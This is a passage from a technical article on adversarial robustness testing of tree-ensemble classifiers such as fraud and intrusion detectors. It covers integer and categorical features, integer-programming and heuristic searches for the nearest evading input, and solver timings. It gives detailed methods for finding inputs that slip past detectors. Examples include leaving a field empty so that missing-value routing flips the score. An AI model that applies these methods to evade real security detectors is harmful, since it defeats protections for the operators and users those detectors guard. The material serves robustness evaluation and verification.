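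$$n < \tau \iff n \leq \lceil \tau \rceil - 1, \qquad\qquad n \leq \tau \iff n \leq \lfloor \tau \rfloor$$

For an integer feature, the interval $[l, u)$ contains the whole numbers from $\lceil l \rceil$ to $\lceil u \rceil - 1$, and $(l, u]$ contains those from $\lfloor l \rfloor + 1$ to $\lfloor u \rfloor$. If the first number in the range is larger than the last, the box contains no valid value and the search can discard it. Otherwise, the feature keeps its current value if that value is in the range and moves to the nearer end if not, without needing a guard step.

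In the running example, the split values 3.5 and 4.0 both round up to 4. Trees A and B therefore both go left exactly when the count is at most 3, and their splits merge into one. Tree C's split value of 6.5 separates 6 from 7. This leaves three ranges for the count and two for the amount:

| Count $n$ | Score if $a$ is 4.2 or more | Score if $a$ is under 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
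| 4 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

Only one of the six cells contains evasions. The nearest point in it to $a = 5$, $n = 3$ has $n = 7$ and $a$ just under 4.2, at an L∞ distance of 4. The change in the count alone determines this distance, so the amount can be anything from 1 to just under 4.2 without increasing it. Choosing $a = 4$ avoids the rounding problem.

A search that treats $n$ as continuous finds a much closer evasion. At $n = 3.5$, tree A has switched to −1 and tree B still gives −0.5, so the score is −1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −1.2. The distance is 0.5, but no record can have a count of 3.5, and rounding to 3 or 4 brings the score back to 0.8. This distance is still a correct lower bound on the distance to the nearest valid evasion, but the true distance is eight times as large.

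The treatment of ties matters more for counts than for continuous features. If the same three trees came from a library that sends a value left when it is at most the split value, a split at 3.5 would separate 3 from 4 and a split at 4.0 would separate 4 from 5, so the two would not merge. A count of 4 would go right in tree A and left in tree B, giving a score of −1.2, and the nearest valid evasion would be at distance 1 instead of 4. Zhang and colleagues write their boxes in the "at most" form, although they trained their boosted models with XGBoost. This hardly affects continuous features, but anyone who uses their notation for counts in an XGBoost model has to switch which end of each interval is included.

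Merging also reduces the search. The detector has seven possible leaf tuples if the count is real-valued, but five if it is a whole number, because no whole number reaches both A2 and B1. The conversion to whole numbers has to come before the test for overlapping boxes, because A2 and B1 overlap from 3.5 to 4.0 as real intervals. As ranges of whole numbers, they don't overlap, since A2 starts at 4 and B1 ends at 3. As with real intervals, if every two ranges of whole numbers in a set overlap, they all share a value.

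As a side effect, one move can change the leaf reached in several trees at once. Zhang and colleagues ran into this with image data, where pixels are whole numbers scaled to a smaller range and many trees share a split value. Their search normally changes one leaf at a time, so they had to let it change several when the same split value causes all the changes. Split values that were originally different, such as 3.5 and 4.0, have the same effect once merged.

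### Split values midway or on an observed value

The size of the error from treating a count as continuous depends on where the library puts its split values. scikit-learn's ordinary trees put them midway between two neighboring training values. According to tidypredict, Cubist's split values correspond to values in the training data.

XGBoost's choice of split values depends on the training method and the version. Racket's *Quantile cuts*, a manual page for an XGBoost interface, explains that the "hist" method sorts each feature's values into quantile bins before training. The bin edges are the candidate split values. In version 1.0, XGBoost placed the edges at midpoints for features it summarized with at most 16 values. Later versions generally use observed values.

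Split values are best checked in the trees themselves. In the forum post *Get_split_value_histogram Method Doesn't Return Actual Splits*, a user reports that XGBoost's summary of split values included 2.5, although no tree in the exported model had a split at that value.

Suppose a node separates counts of 3 from counts of 4. If the split value is 3.5, a continuous attack has to move either count by about 0.5 to change sides. If the split value is the observed 4.0 and the model uses "less than", lowering a 4 by 0.0001 is enough to send the record left, while a 3 has to rise by the full 1 to go right. (In an "at most" model with a split value of 3, a tiny increase is enough to move a 3 across.) The smallest real change is 1 in every case. An attack that ignores feature types can therefore give very different robustness estimates for two models that make identical decisions on all whole-number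 inputs.

Midway splits can also fall on whole numbers. If a node contains counts of 3 and 5 but none of 4, the midpoint is 4.0. A single ensemble can therefore have split values of both 3.5 and 4.0, as the running example does. A second flagged record in that example has $a = 5$ and $n = 4$. Lowering its count to 3.9999 changes the score from 0.8 to −1.2. The nearest valid evasion again has $n = 7$, at distance 3, which is 30,000 times the distance of the false evasion.

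Such gaps are a likely place for false evasions. No training record has a count between 3.5 and 4.0, so training had no data with which to correct the combined score of leaves A2 and B1.

### Counts that were standardized before training

Many pipelines subtract the mean $\mu$ from a feature and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ before training, so the trees receive a count $n$ as $z = (n - \mu)/\sigma$. Rounding $z$ to a whole number is wrong because $z = 0$ corresponds to the mean, which usually isn't a possible count. Converting each split value $\tau$ back to $\mu + \sigma\tau$ and then applying the whole-number rule is correct in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can shift the result by one when a split value lies on an observed count.

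Suppose the running example's count has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Standardizing turns both a count of 4 and tree B's split value of 4.0 into 0.2. In single precision, 0.2 is stored as about 0.200000003. Converting this back gives about 4.0000000075, which rounds up to 5, so the rule for going left becomes "at most 4" when it should be "at most 3". A search with this rule reports $n = 4$ as an evasion at distance 1. But XGBoost rounds the input 0.2 to the same stored number as the split value, so the input isn't smaller and goes right, and the real score is 0.8.

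The tester can avoid the conversion by running whole counts through the pipeline's own preprocessing and comparing the results with each split value exactly as the model does, to find the smallest count that goes right. With a range of 0 to 10, this takes at most 11 comparisons per split value. For larger ranges, a binary search works because standardizing preserves order.

*Issues when switching to float*, from ONNX (a format for moving trained models between programs), shows that converting a model to single precision can cause large prediction errors when its integer features are standardized. Its example, designed to fail, trains a regression tree of depth 10 on ten features that were converted to integers of different sizes and then standardized. After conversion to single precision throughout, the largest prediction error was about 191. It fell to 0.00002 when the converted model standardized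 the features in double precision and rounded them to single precision just before the tree.

### Flags, categories and missing values

A yes/no feature is an integer feature with a range of 0 to 1. Under the "less than" rule, every split value above 0 and up to 1 separates 0 from 1, so all these splits merge into one. Kantchelian and colleagues use a single variable for each such feature, and note that tree libraries usually split at 0.5 but don't have to.

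One-hot columns also need a joint rule. Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program requires exactly $K - 1$ of the $K$ columns in a group to be below 0.5, which leaves exactly one column at 1.

Some libraries can split on categories directly. In XGBoost's prediction code (*predict_fn.h*, 2021), such a node tests whether the input's category belongs to a set. The leaf box then has a set of allowed categories instead of an interval. If the original category is in that set, it stays. Otherwise the attacker can switch to any allowed category, and the rules determine how much that switch adds to the distance. The numbers that encode the categories don't affect the distance, so moving from code 2 to code 3 isn't a smaller change than moving from 2 to 9.

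Checking leaf boxes only in pairs also fails for categorical features. Suppose a color can be red, green or blue, and three leaves in different trees each exclude a different color. Any two of these leaves share a color, but no color reaches all three. The same happens with one-hot columns. A search that checks only pairs would accept this impossible combination and could report a false evasion. A proof that no evasion exists would still hold, because the search covers every possible combination as well as some impossible ones.

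A missing value needs separate treatment because it isn't a number. XGBoost learns during training which way each node should send missing values, so blanking a field can reach a combination of leaves that no number reaches. In the running example, suppose a missing count goes right in tree A and left in tree B. With $a = 5$, tree C gives +0.3 regardless of the count, so the score is −1.2. The attacker evades the detector by leaving the count empty, although no whole number up to 6 would work. The rules on valid inputs determine whether an attacker can leave a field empty. If empty fields are allowed, the search should treat "missing" as one extra value of the feature, with its own path through every tree.

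Libraries also differ in how they handle missing values at a split. If the training data had no missing values, H2O sends them in the direction most training records took, according to *Missing Values*, a page of the machine-learning platform's documentation. XGBoost's trees treat the empty entries of a sparse table as missing, according to its FAQ. Converting that table to a dense one may fill those entries with 0, a valid number that can go the other way. The attack therefore has to store its inputs in the same form as the deployed system.

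### When to enforce the types

The simplest approach is to run an attack that ignores types and round the result. This works with any attack program, but the rounding often undoes the evasion. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds counts back toward their original values, which guarantees that they stay within the limits. That suits a gradient attack, which may have moved well past the decision boundary, but it works badly with an attack that stops at the nearest edge. If an attacker raises a count from 3 to 3.5 to cross a split, rounding back returns it to 3, on the original side. Rounding away from the original gives 4, which stays across the split but in the running example also crosses tree B's split. In other cases, rounding away could exceed the budget.

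Another option is to restore valid feature types after every step. The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, designed for neural networks, rounds counts to the nearest whole number and keeps one-hot groups valid in each iteration, then checks whether the input fools the model. This is better than rounding once at the end because the attack can continue if the rounded input fails to fool the model.

Rounding can keep a count from ever moving, because a step of less than 0.5 rounds back to where it started. Ben-Tov and colleagues' pseudocode also clips the input to the budget after rounding, which can make a count fractional again. For example, if the budget ends at 3.33, a count of 4 is clipped to 3.33. Rounding the budget's ends inward before clipping prevents this.

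Zaro also rounds counts after each change, in a search that tries values just below and just above each split value. Rounding to the nearest whole number can send a value to the wrong side of the split. For example, a value just below a split at 4.0 is meant to go left, but it rounds to 4 and goes right. The search should instead use the whole numbers on the two sides of the split, here 3 and 4.

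Building the types into the search avoids these repairs. The tester converts the split values once, discards boxes without a valid value, and searches only what remains. In the running example, this leads directly to $n = 7$, or to a proof that no evasion exists if the count can't exceed 6. Rounding the false evasion at 3.5 shows only that this one attempt failed. For tree ensembles, building the types in seems clearly the best of the three options, since the conversion takes little computation and makes the search smaller. The main drawback is that the tester has to write or adapt an attack instead of using a standard one.

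### Attacks with and without type rules on a CatBoost model

Silva and colleagues compared attacks that ignore feature types with versions that restore them. They tested only one model, a classifier trained on network-intrusion data with the boosting library CatBoost, which used the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state as features. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test records, of which the model classified 99.3% correctly. After each attack finished, the type-restoring versions rounded the byte count to a whole number and kept only the highest value in each one-hot group.

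The table gives the share of predictions that changed when the attack could aim for any other class:

| Attack | Types ignored | Types restored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 0% |

Silva and colleagues say that the vast majority of the unrestricted HSJA results were invalid but don't give a count. Their statistics suggest that nearly all were. Columns for the connection state, which should hold only 0 or 1, reached values as high as 247,739. A valid record has a nonzero value in only one of these columns, but each column had roughly 800 nonzero values, close to the 818 records whose predictions changed.

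A2PM, an attack made for tabular data, changed 89.2% of predictions while following the type rules. Valid changes that fooled the model were therefore common, and rounding at the end had missed many of them, so the drop from 81.8% to 42.9% does not show the model's true robustness. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, while HSJA took more than three minutes.

Invalid results also distorted the study's overall robustness score, but in the opposite direction. Giving implausible examples less weight cut HSJA's 81.8% to 0.12%. In the worst case, the model scored 73 out of 100 against the unrestricted attacks and 13 against the set that followed the type rules. Only the second set included A2PM, so the type rules alone don't explain the gap. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at every step in future work. All four attacks used only the model's outputs, so a search that uses the split values might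 find valid evasions that they missed.

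## Finding the nearest evasion exactly with an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest evasion by translating the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, where some of the variables have to be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi (commercial) and SCIP (open source) can solve it. The final version of the paper is from 2016, and Zaro still used the program ten years later.

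### Split variables and leaf variables

Each split value $\tau_i$ of a feature gets a binary variable that records on which side of it the changed input $x'$ lies:

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x'_k < \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nodes that test the same feature against the same value share one variable, even if they are in different trees. If a feature has the split values $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$, its variables have to satisfy

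$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_K$$

because a number below one split value is also below every larger one. That leaves $K + 1$ possible settings, one for each interval between split values.

Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, which should end up at 1 for the leaf that $x'$ reaches and at 0 for the others. In every tree, the leaf variables have to add up to 1. At the root, the split variable also has to agree with the side on which the reached leaf lies:

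$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{left}} l_j \;=\; p_{\text{root}} \;=\; 1 - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{right}} l_j$$

At the other internal nodes, the same condition holds with inequalities:

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{left}} l_j \;\leq\; p_{\text{node}} \;\leq\; 1 - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{right}} l_j$$

The inner nodes need this weaker form because the input may never reach them. When it doesn't, both sums are 0, and the split variable can be 0 or 1, depending on the feature's value.

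These constraints determine the leaf. If the root's variable is 1, all leaf variables on its right side must be 0. Each later node on the path rules out one side of what remains, until a single leaf is left. Its variable must be 1 because the leaf variables sum to 1. The leaf variables are therefore always 0 or 1, even though the program declares them as continuous. Kantchelian and colleagues declare them this way so that the solver has fewer variables to try out.

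The last constraint is misclassification. With $v_j$ for the value of leaf $j$, a flagged input needs

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j v_j\, l_j \leq 0$$

or the operator's own threshold in place of 0. An attack in the other direction needs a score strictly above 0, which a linear program can't express, so the tester has to require a small positive margin. Kantchelian and colleagues write "at least 0" here, although by their own rule a score of exactly 0 doesn't change the class. This matters for forests that count votes, where exact ties can occur.

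The program is about as large as the model, with at most one split variable per internal node, one variable per leaf and roughly two constraints per node. For Kumar's earthquake model, it has at most 2,280 binary and 2,380 continuous variables, even though there are some $10^{137}$ conceivable leaf tuples. The leaf constraints also express "if this, then that" without the usual trick of multiplying a variable by a very large constant, which tends to weaken the lower bounds that a solver relies on.

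### The distance as a weighted sum of split variables

The split variables identify the interval a feature moves to, and the interval determines the smallest possible change. Number the intervals from 0 to $K$, so that interval $m$ is $[\tau_m, \tau_{m+1})$, and let $D_m$ be the cost of moving the original value $x$ into it:

$$D_m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is already in the interval} \\ (\tau_m - x)^\rho & \text{if } x < \tau_m \\ (x - \tau_{m+1} + g)^\rho & \text{if } x \geq \tau_{m+1} \end{cases}$$

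Here $g$ is the guard step and $\rho$ is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2. The feature's share of the objective is then

$$D_K + \sum_{i=1}^{K} (D_{i-1} - D_i)\, p_i$$

In interval $m$, the variables $p_{m+1}$ to $p_K$ are 1 and the rest are 0. The remaining differences add up to $D_m - D_K$, so the whole expression equals $D_m$.

For L0, every interval except the original one adds 1 to the distance. For L2, the program minimizes the sum of squares, and the tester takes the root afterwards. The program stays linear because the squares are constants in the weights. For L∞, the program minimizes an extra variable $b$ and requires each feature's expression, with $\rho = 1$, to be at most $b$. For a count feature, $D_m$ is the distance to the nearer end of the range of whole numbers, without a guard step.

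Anyone implementing this from the paper should use the formula above or check the result by hand. In the printed system of equations, the split values are off by one index from the middle onwards, and the guard step has the wrong sign. The weights in the paper's small worked example are correct.

The costs $D_m$ can come from any function that adds up over features, not just a distance. One example is the weighted attack cost that Chen and colleagues minimize in their work on cost-aware trees.

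### The program for the three-tree detector

The running example has four split variables. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$ be 1 when the count is below 3.5, 4.0 and 6.5, and let $q$ be 1 when the amount is below 4.2. The leaf variables have the names of their leaves. For the flagged input $a = 5$, $n = 3$ and L∞, a tester who treats the count as continuous gets this program, leaving out the guard step:

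$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\; & b \\
\text{ordering:}\quad & u_1 \leq u_2 \leq v \\
\text{tree A:}\quad & A_1 + A_2 = 1, \quad A_1 = u_1 \\
\text{tree B:}\quad & B_1 + B_2 = 1, \quad B_1 = u_2 \\
\text{tree C:}\quad & C_1 + C_2 + C_3 = 1, \quad C_1 + C_2 = q, \quad C_1 \leq v \leq 1 - C_2 \\
\text{score:}\quad & A_1 - A_2 - 0.5B_1 + 1.5B_2 + 0.3C_1 - 1.5C_2 + 0.3C_3 \leq 0 \\
\text{count:}\quad & 3.5 - 0.5u_1 - 0.5u_2 - 2.5v \leq b \\
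\text{amount:}\quad & 0.8q \leq b
\end{aligned}
$$

Substituting the tree constraints into the score gives $0.8 + 2u_1 - 2u_2 - 1.8C_2$. We can push this below 0 by setting $C_2 = 1$, which takes a low amount and a high count, or by setting $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 1$, which puts the count at 3.5 or more but below 4.0. The second option requires a much smaller change. The solver returns $b = 0.5$ with a count of 3.5, which is the false evasion from the previous section.

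Merging the two splits means using one variable $u$ for both, or adding the constraint $u_1 = u_2$. The score becomes $0.8 - 1.8C_2$, and only the first way remains. The distances must also use the converted split values, 4 and 7, instead of 3.5, 4.0 and 6.5. Merging the splits but still measuring to 6.5 would give a distance of 3.5 and a count of 6.5. With both corrections, the count constraint is $4 - u - 3v \leq b$, and the solver returns $b = 4$ with $u = v = 0$ and $q = 1$, which is the correct answer of a count of 7 and an amount under 4.2.

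The other distances change only the objective:

| Distance | Objective | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | $1 - u + q$ | 2 |
| L1 | $4 - u - 3v + 0.8q$ | 4.8 |
| L2 (squared) | $16 - u - 15v + 0.64q$ | 16.64, so a distance of about 4.08 |
| L∞ | $b$ | 4 |

The solver finds the minimum by branch and bound. It first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. In the merged L∞ program, the score constraint then requires $C_2$ to be at least 4/9, so $u$ and $v$ can be at most 5/9, and the distance is at least $4 - 4 \times 5/9$, or about 1.78. The solver then tries both values of $v$. With $v = 1$, $C_2$ has to be 0 and the score stays at 0.8, so this branch has no solution. With $v = 0$, $u$ is also 0 and the distance is 4. Setting $q$ to 1 completes the solution without adding distance. In a large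 model, the solver repeats these steps many thousands of times and drops every branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance of the best evasion so far.

### Writing the attacker's rules as constraints

Most rules about single features can be enforced by fixing some of the split variables. The tester sets $p_i = 1$ for every split value above $h$ to keep a feature at or below $h$, and $p_i = 0$ for every split value at or below $\ell$ to keep it at or above $\ell$. A frozen feature keeps all its split variables at their original settings, and a feature that can only rise has its original value as the lower limit. An L∞ budget limits each feature to an interval, which is enforced in the same way. Fixing variables makes the program smaller, so strict rules usually make it easier to solve.

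In the running example, an evasion needs $C_2 = 1$, and therefore $q = 1$ and $v = 0$. Four of the rules that removed every evasion in the section on what the attacker may change now take one line each:

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| only the count can change | $q = 0$ |
| the count is at most 6 | $v = 1$ |
| the count can only fall | $u = 1$ |
| the total cost is at most 5 | $4 - u - 3v + 2q \leq 5$ |

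Each of them contradicts $q = 1$, $v = 0$ or both together, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

One-hot groups need the joint constraint from the previous section, that the split variables of $K$ columns add up to $K - 1$. This is correct only if every column in the group has a variable, and a column that no tree splits on has none. For example, if a color can be red, green or blue and the trees never test for blue, applying the constraint to the red and green columns alone would rule out blue. The tester can add a variable for the missing column or require the existing $K'$ variables to add up to at least $K' - 1$. The objective should count only the change in the original category's column, so that a switch of category counts as one change.

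A relation between features, such as minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum, is about values, and the split variables only give intervals. The program therefore needs a variable for the value $x'$ itself. With $\tau_0$ and $\tau_{K+1}$ for the feature's lower and upper limits, two constraints tie it to the right interval:

$$\tau_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} (\tau_i - \tau_{i-1})(1 - p_i) \;\leq\; x' \;\leq\; \tau_{K+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} (\tau_{i+1} - \tau_i)\, p_i - g\,p_K$$

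Once the values are in the program, the ordering adds only two inequalities. The distance must then be computed from $x'$, because the nearest edge of the interval may violate the ordering. For L1, each feature gets a variable that is at least $x' - x$ and at least $x - x'$, and the program minimizes the sum of these variables. Zaro's program included orderings of this kind, along with frozen features, whole-number features and an L∞ budget.

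### Reading the solver's answer

| Answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Optimal | the distance to the nearest evasion, if the real model confirms the input |
| Infeasible | no valid evasion exists under the rules, or within the budget if there is one |
| Time limit, with a solution | an upper bound if the real model confirms the input, and the solver's lower bound |
| Time limit, without a solution | only the solver's lower bound |
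| A solution the real model rejects | nothing yet |

A test with a fixed budget often doesn't require finding the nearest evasion. The solver can stop once it has a confirmed evasion within the budget or a lower bound on the distance that exceeds the budget. In the running example, the first lower bound of 1.78 rules out evasions within a distance of 1.5 before any branching.

Infeasibility proves that no allowed evasion exists only if the constraints describe the right set of inputs. A trained model normally assigns some valid inputs to each class, so if there is no budget and the limits are wide, infeasibility usually comes from a mistake such as the forbidden blue category. Two checks catch many of these mistakes. The program's score should equal the model's when all split variables are fixed at the original input's settings, and a real record of the other class that obeys the rules should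 satisfy every constraint.

A solver's solution can also fail in the real model because of numerical tolerance. Solvers compute in floating point, accept slightly violated constraints, and treat 0.999999 as 1. For example, if the amount must be at least 0.6 times the count, a count of 7 requires an amount of at least 4.2, while leaf C2 requires at most $4.2 - g$, where $g$ is the guard step. If $g$ is smaller than the solver's tolerance, the solver can return $a = 4.2$, $n = 7$ as an evasion, although the real score is 0.8. Counting the amount in whole cents makes the conflict clear, because the amount then has to be at least 420 and at most 419.

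The score has the same problem near the threshold. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* when computing counterfactual explanations, which show someone the smallest change that would have altered a decision. Finding one is the same optimization problem as finding the nearest evasion. They tightened Gurobi's tolerances to $10^{-9}$ and required the score to clear the threshold by $10^{-7}$, down from $10^{-4}$ in the original setup. That margin is too small for some models, because in XGBoost's single-precision arithmetic one addition with a result between 1 and 2 can be off by about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and the total error from adding a few trees can exceed the margin.

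A larger margin makes a reported evasion more reliable, but it weakens a proof that none exists because the search ignores evasions that only just cross the threshold. For a proof, the tester should move the margin to the other side of the threshold and look for inputs with a score up to slightly above 0. If that program is infeasible, small errors in the score can't hide an evasion.

When the real model rejects a solution, the tester doesn't have to leave the input undecided, as Zaro did, but can score a point further inside the same cell, away from the edges. If that point evades the model, it gives an upper bound only slightly above the solver's distance. If it doesn't, and the cell's true score is clearly on the original side, the tester can exclude this cell and run the solver again. With $p^*$ for the rejected setting, the extra constraint is

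$$\sum_{i:\,p^*_i = 0} p_i \;+ \sum_{i:\,p^*_i = 1} (1 - p_i) \;\geq\; 1$$

which requires at least one split variable to change.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, here with one pass through the trees, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. They show that the problem is as hard as other NP-complete problems by translating 3-SAT into trees.

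A 3-SAT formula has $m$ clauses, each joining three yes/no variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable becomes a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a tree that tests its three features in turn. A clause is false for only one combination of its variables. For example, "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$" is false only when $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false. In each tree, the leaf for the false combination has the value $-m$, and all other leaves have the value +1.

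An assignment that satisfies the formula reaches a +1 leaf in every tree and scores $m$. If it fails any clause, its score is at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding such an input in any tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The result is about the worst case, and trained models may be much easier. It also concerns whether any input gets the other class, which is seldom in doubt for a trained model. However, knowing a distant evasion doesn't make it easy in general to find a near one. Suppose we add a feature $z$, which starts at 0, and a tree that adds $m^2 + 1$ to the score when $z$ is at least 10. Raising $z$ to 10 then always gives a positive score. But within an L∞ distance of 1, $z$ can't reach 10 and the original features can still take every combination of true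 and false, so the search is as hard as before.

The construction needs both many features and many trees. The number of cells grows only polynomially with the number of splits if the number of features is fixed, and so does the number of leaf tuples if the number of trees is fixed. Neither fact helps much with 100 trees and 50 features, so the time a solver takes on such a model has to be measured experimentally.

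### How long solvers take

Khouna and colleagues compared several exact methods on ten tabular data sets, with a limit of 900 seconds per input. The integer program they tested was OCEAN, solved with Gurobi 12. OCEAN is a later design from Parmentier and Vidal's *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), and it handles mixed feature types and relations between features. Their own method, CPCF, uses constraint programming. It gives each numeric feature one variable that records which interval the value falls in, instead of a binary variable for each split value, and repeatedly removes intervals that can no longer be part of a solution.

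The table shows median times to a proven optimum for random forests of 100 trees with a depth of at most 5, under L1 and with eight threads. Both methods were fastest on Students Performance and slowest on Spambase among the ten data sets.

| Data set | Features (continuous) | Integer program | Constraint program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students Performance | 30 (0) | 5.8 s | 1.4 s |
| Adult | 11 (2) | 10.3 s | 4.6 s |
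| Seeds | 7 (7) | 20.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Online News Popularity | 47 (37) | 41.9 s | 6.3 s |
| Spambase | 57 (57) | 61.9 s | 11.6 s |

At this model size, both methods solved more than 99% of the inputs for boosted trees and for forests. The times in the table include building the program, and the search alone took about equally long with either method. A tester with many inputs can build the program once and change only the objective and the fixed variables for each input, so the choice between the two methods matters less than it appears from the table. For forests in which each tree casts one vote, a third method based on Boolean satisfiability was the fastest. OCEAN also becomes a quadratic program under L2, whereas the 2016 program stays linear.

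Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) used the 2016 program in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They solved it with SCIP on a single core, and checked only whether an evasion exists within a fixed L∞ budget, which can be much easier than finding the nearest one. Verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds on six data sets. Verifying ordinary random forests took about ten times as long as verifying ordinary boosted trees. The tuned models differed in depth and number of trees, so it's unclear how much of this gap comes from the type of model.

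In a separate test on random forests, Gerlach and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. Solving time grew exponentially with both, or at least as a high power. Using a tenth of the trees made solving between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, so times from a small model are a poor guide to times for a large one. Chen and colleagues say the 2016 program takes up to an hour per input in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver ran for more than a day on a model they had hardened against attack.

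Exact search therefore seems practical for a few hundred inputs and a model of about 100 shallow trees. For larger models, a tester can run it with a time limit on a sample of inputs and start the solver from an evasion found by a faster search, such as the leaf-tuple attack.

### Seven models on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They used the integer program to compute the tree ensembles' distances to the nearest evasion. They trained the models on 11,876 images and tested them on 1,990, each with 28 × 28 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacks started from 100 images that all seven models classified correctly.

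| Model | Size | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, L1 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, L2 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (scikit-learn) | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | 30 per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | best found |
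| Support vector machine | Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best found |

They chose each model's settings to minimize its error on the test images, because they wanted the best model of each kind rather than a fair comparison of accuracy. The five nonlinear models are practically tied, since an error of 0.20% is four images and 0.25% is five.

Kantchelian and colleagues show the median distances in a box plot without giving the numbers. The two tree ensembles were the least robust models, and they describe the L1 and L2 changes that fooled them as negligible. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to evade, although its distances are only upper bounds. The random forest was easier to evade than the ensemble of linear classifiers, and this is the cleanest comparison because the two models had the same test error and their distances were exact.

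The linear model with the L1 penalty was clearly easier to evade than the one with the L2 penalty, although their errors were equal. This may help explain why some models are brittle. An L1 penalty concentrates large weights on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels move the score a lot.

The experiment treated brightness as continuous, while MNIST stores it in 256 levels about 0.004 apart. With a guard step of 0.0001, the solver can choose a value between two levels, which no stored image can contain. For the trees, the exact distances are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker would need with real image files, and the smallest ones may be well below the true values. The paper doesn't report distances restricted to the stored levels, so it's unclear how much of the trees' apparent brittleness comes from treating brightness as continuous.

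## Faster searches that follow features and leaves

Exact search can take minutes or hours per input on a model with hundreds of deep trees. Heuristic searches use the same split and leaf values and often finish in a fraction of a second, but they can only find evasions, not prove that none exists. Some start at the original input and change one feature at a time until the class flips. The leaf-tuple attack instead starts from an evasion far from the original and moves it closer by swapping one leaf at a time.

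### The best single change in one pass

Kantchelian and colleagues also developed a fast search for models on which their integer program takes too long to solve. The search tries to change as few features as possible (L0). In each round, it considers every input that differs from the current one in a single feature and picks the one whose score moves furthest toward the other class. It stops when the class changes.

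Finding the best single change takes the most computation. The direct method tries one value from every interval between split values and runs the whole model each time. The digit classifier has 1,000 trees of depth 4, so there are up to 15,000 values to try. Each one takes about 4,000 comparisons to score, for a total of up to about 60 million per round.

Symbolic prediction avoids most of this work by following all single-feature changes down a tree at once. As it moves from the root toward the leaves, it records which feature has to change and into which interval. At each node, only the branch that the current input does not take requires a new change, in the feature tested there. The algorithm enters that branch only if no other feature has already had to change and the recorded interval still contains a value. For each new leaf, it records the feature, the interval, and the difference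 between the new leaf value and the current one.

For the flagged input $a = 5$, $n = 3$ in the running example, with whole-number counts, it finds three leaves:

| New leaf | Feature to change | New value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | count | 4 to 10 | −2 |
| B2 | count | 4 to 10 | +2 |
| C1 | amount | under 4.2 | 0 |

Leaf C2 is missing because reaching it requires both a lower amount and a higher count. The algorithm then adds up the changes that apply to the same feature and the same values. Here, the −2 and +2 for the count cancel out.

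For the digit classifier, one round of the search visits at most 31,000 nodes and then sorts the results. The running time grows as $|f| \log |f|$, where $|f|$ is the number of splits in the model. The gain over the direct method is closer to a factor of the number of trees than to the exponential improvement that Kantchelian and colleagues claim. The search was still fast enough for them to use during training. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, it changed up to 28 pixels in each of 11,876 images, producing more than 11 million altered images in total.

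To produce valid inputs, the search has to skip frozen features, convert and clip the intervals as for any other attack, and count a one-hot group as one feature. It ignores how far a feature moves, so a tester who limits the size of changes should clip the intervals to that limit first.

### Trying both sides of every split

Zaro's 2026 coordinate search is easier to implement because it needs only a list of the split values and a way to score inputs. For each feature the attacker controls, it tries a value just below and just above each split value inside the budget, as well as both ends of the allowed interval. It keeps the value with the lowest attack score and moves on to the next feature, making three passes over all features.

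To save time, the search considers at most 24 split values per input and feature, chosen at random if there are more. With 24 or fewer, it finds the exact best value of that feature while the others stay fixed, because the score is constant between neighboring split values. For counts, the result is exact only if the search tries the whole numbers on both sides of each split.

Zaro added this method because a simpler black-box search tried only the two ends of each interval and could miss evading values between them. Suppose the running example's trees came from a library that sends ties left, so that a count of 4 evades the detector but counts of 3 and 5 don't. With a budget of 2, an attacker starting from a count of 3 can reach 1 to 5. The score stays at 0.8 at both ends, but a search that checks values next to the splits finds the evasion at 4.

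### Changes that only work together

With the original "less than" trees, the nearest valid evasion has a count of 7 and an amount just under 4.2. Lowering only the amount leaves the score at 0.8, as does any valid change to only the count, so a search that accepts only improvements never leaves its starting point.

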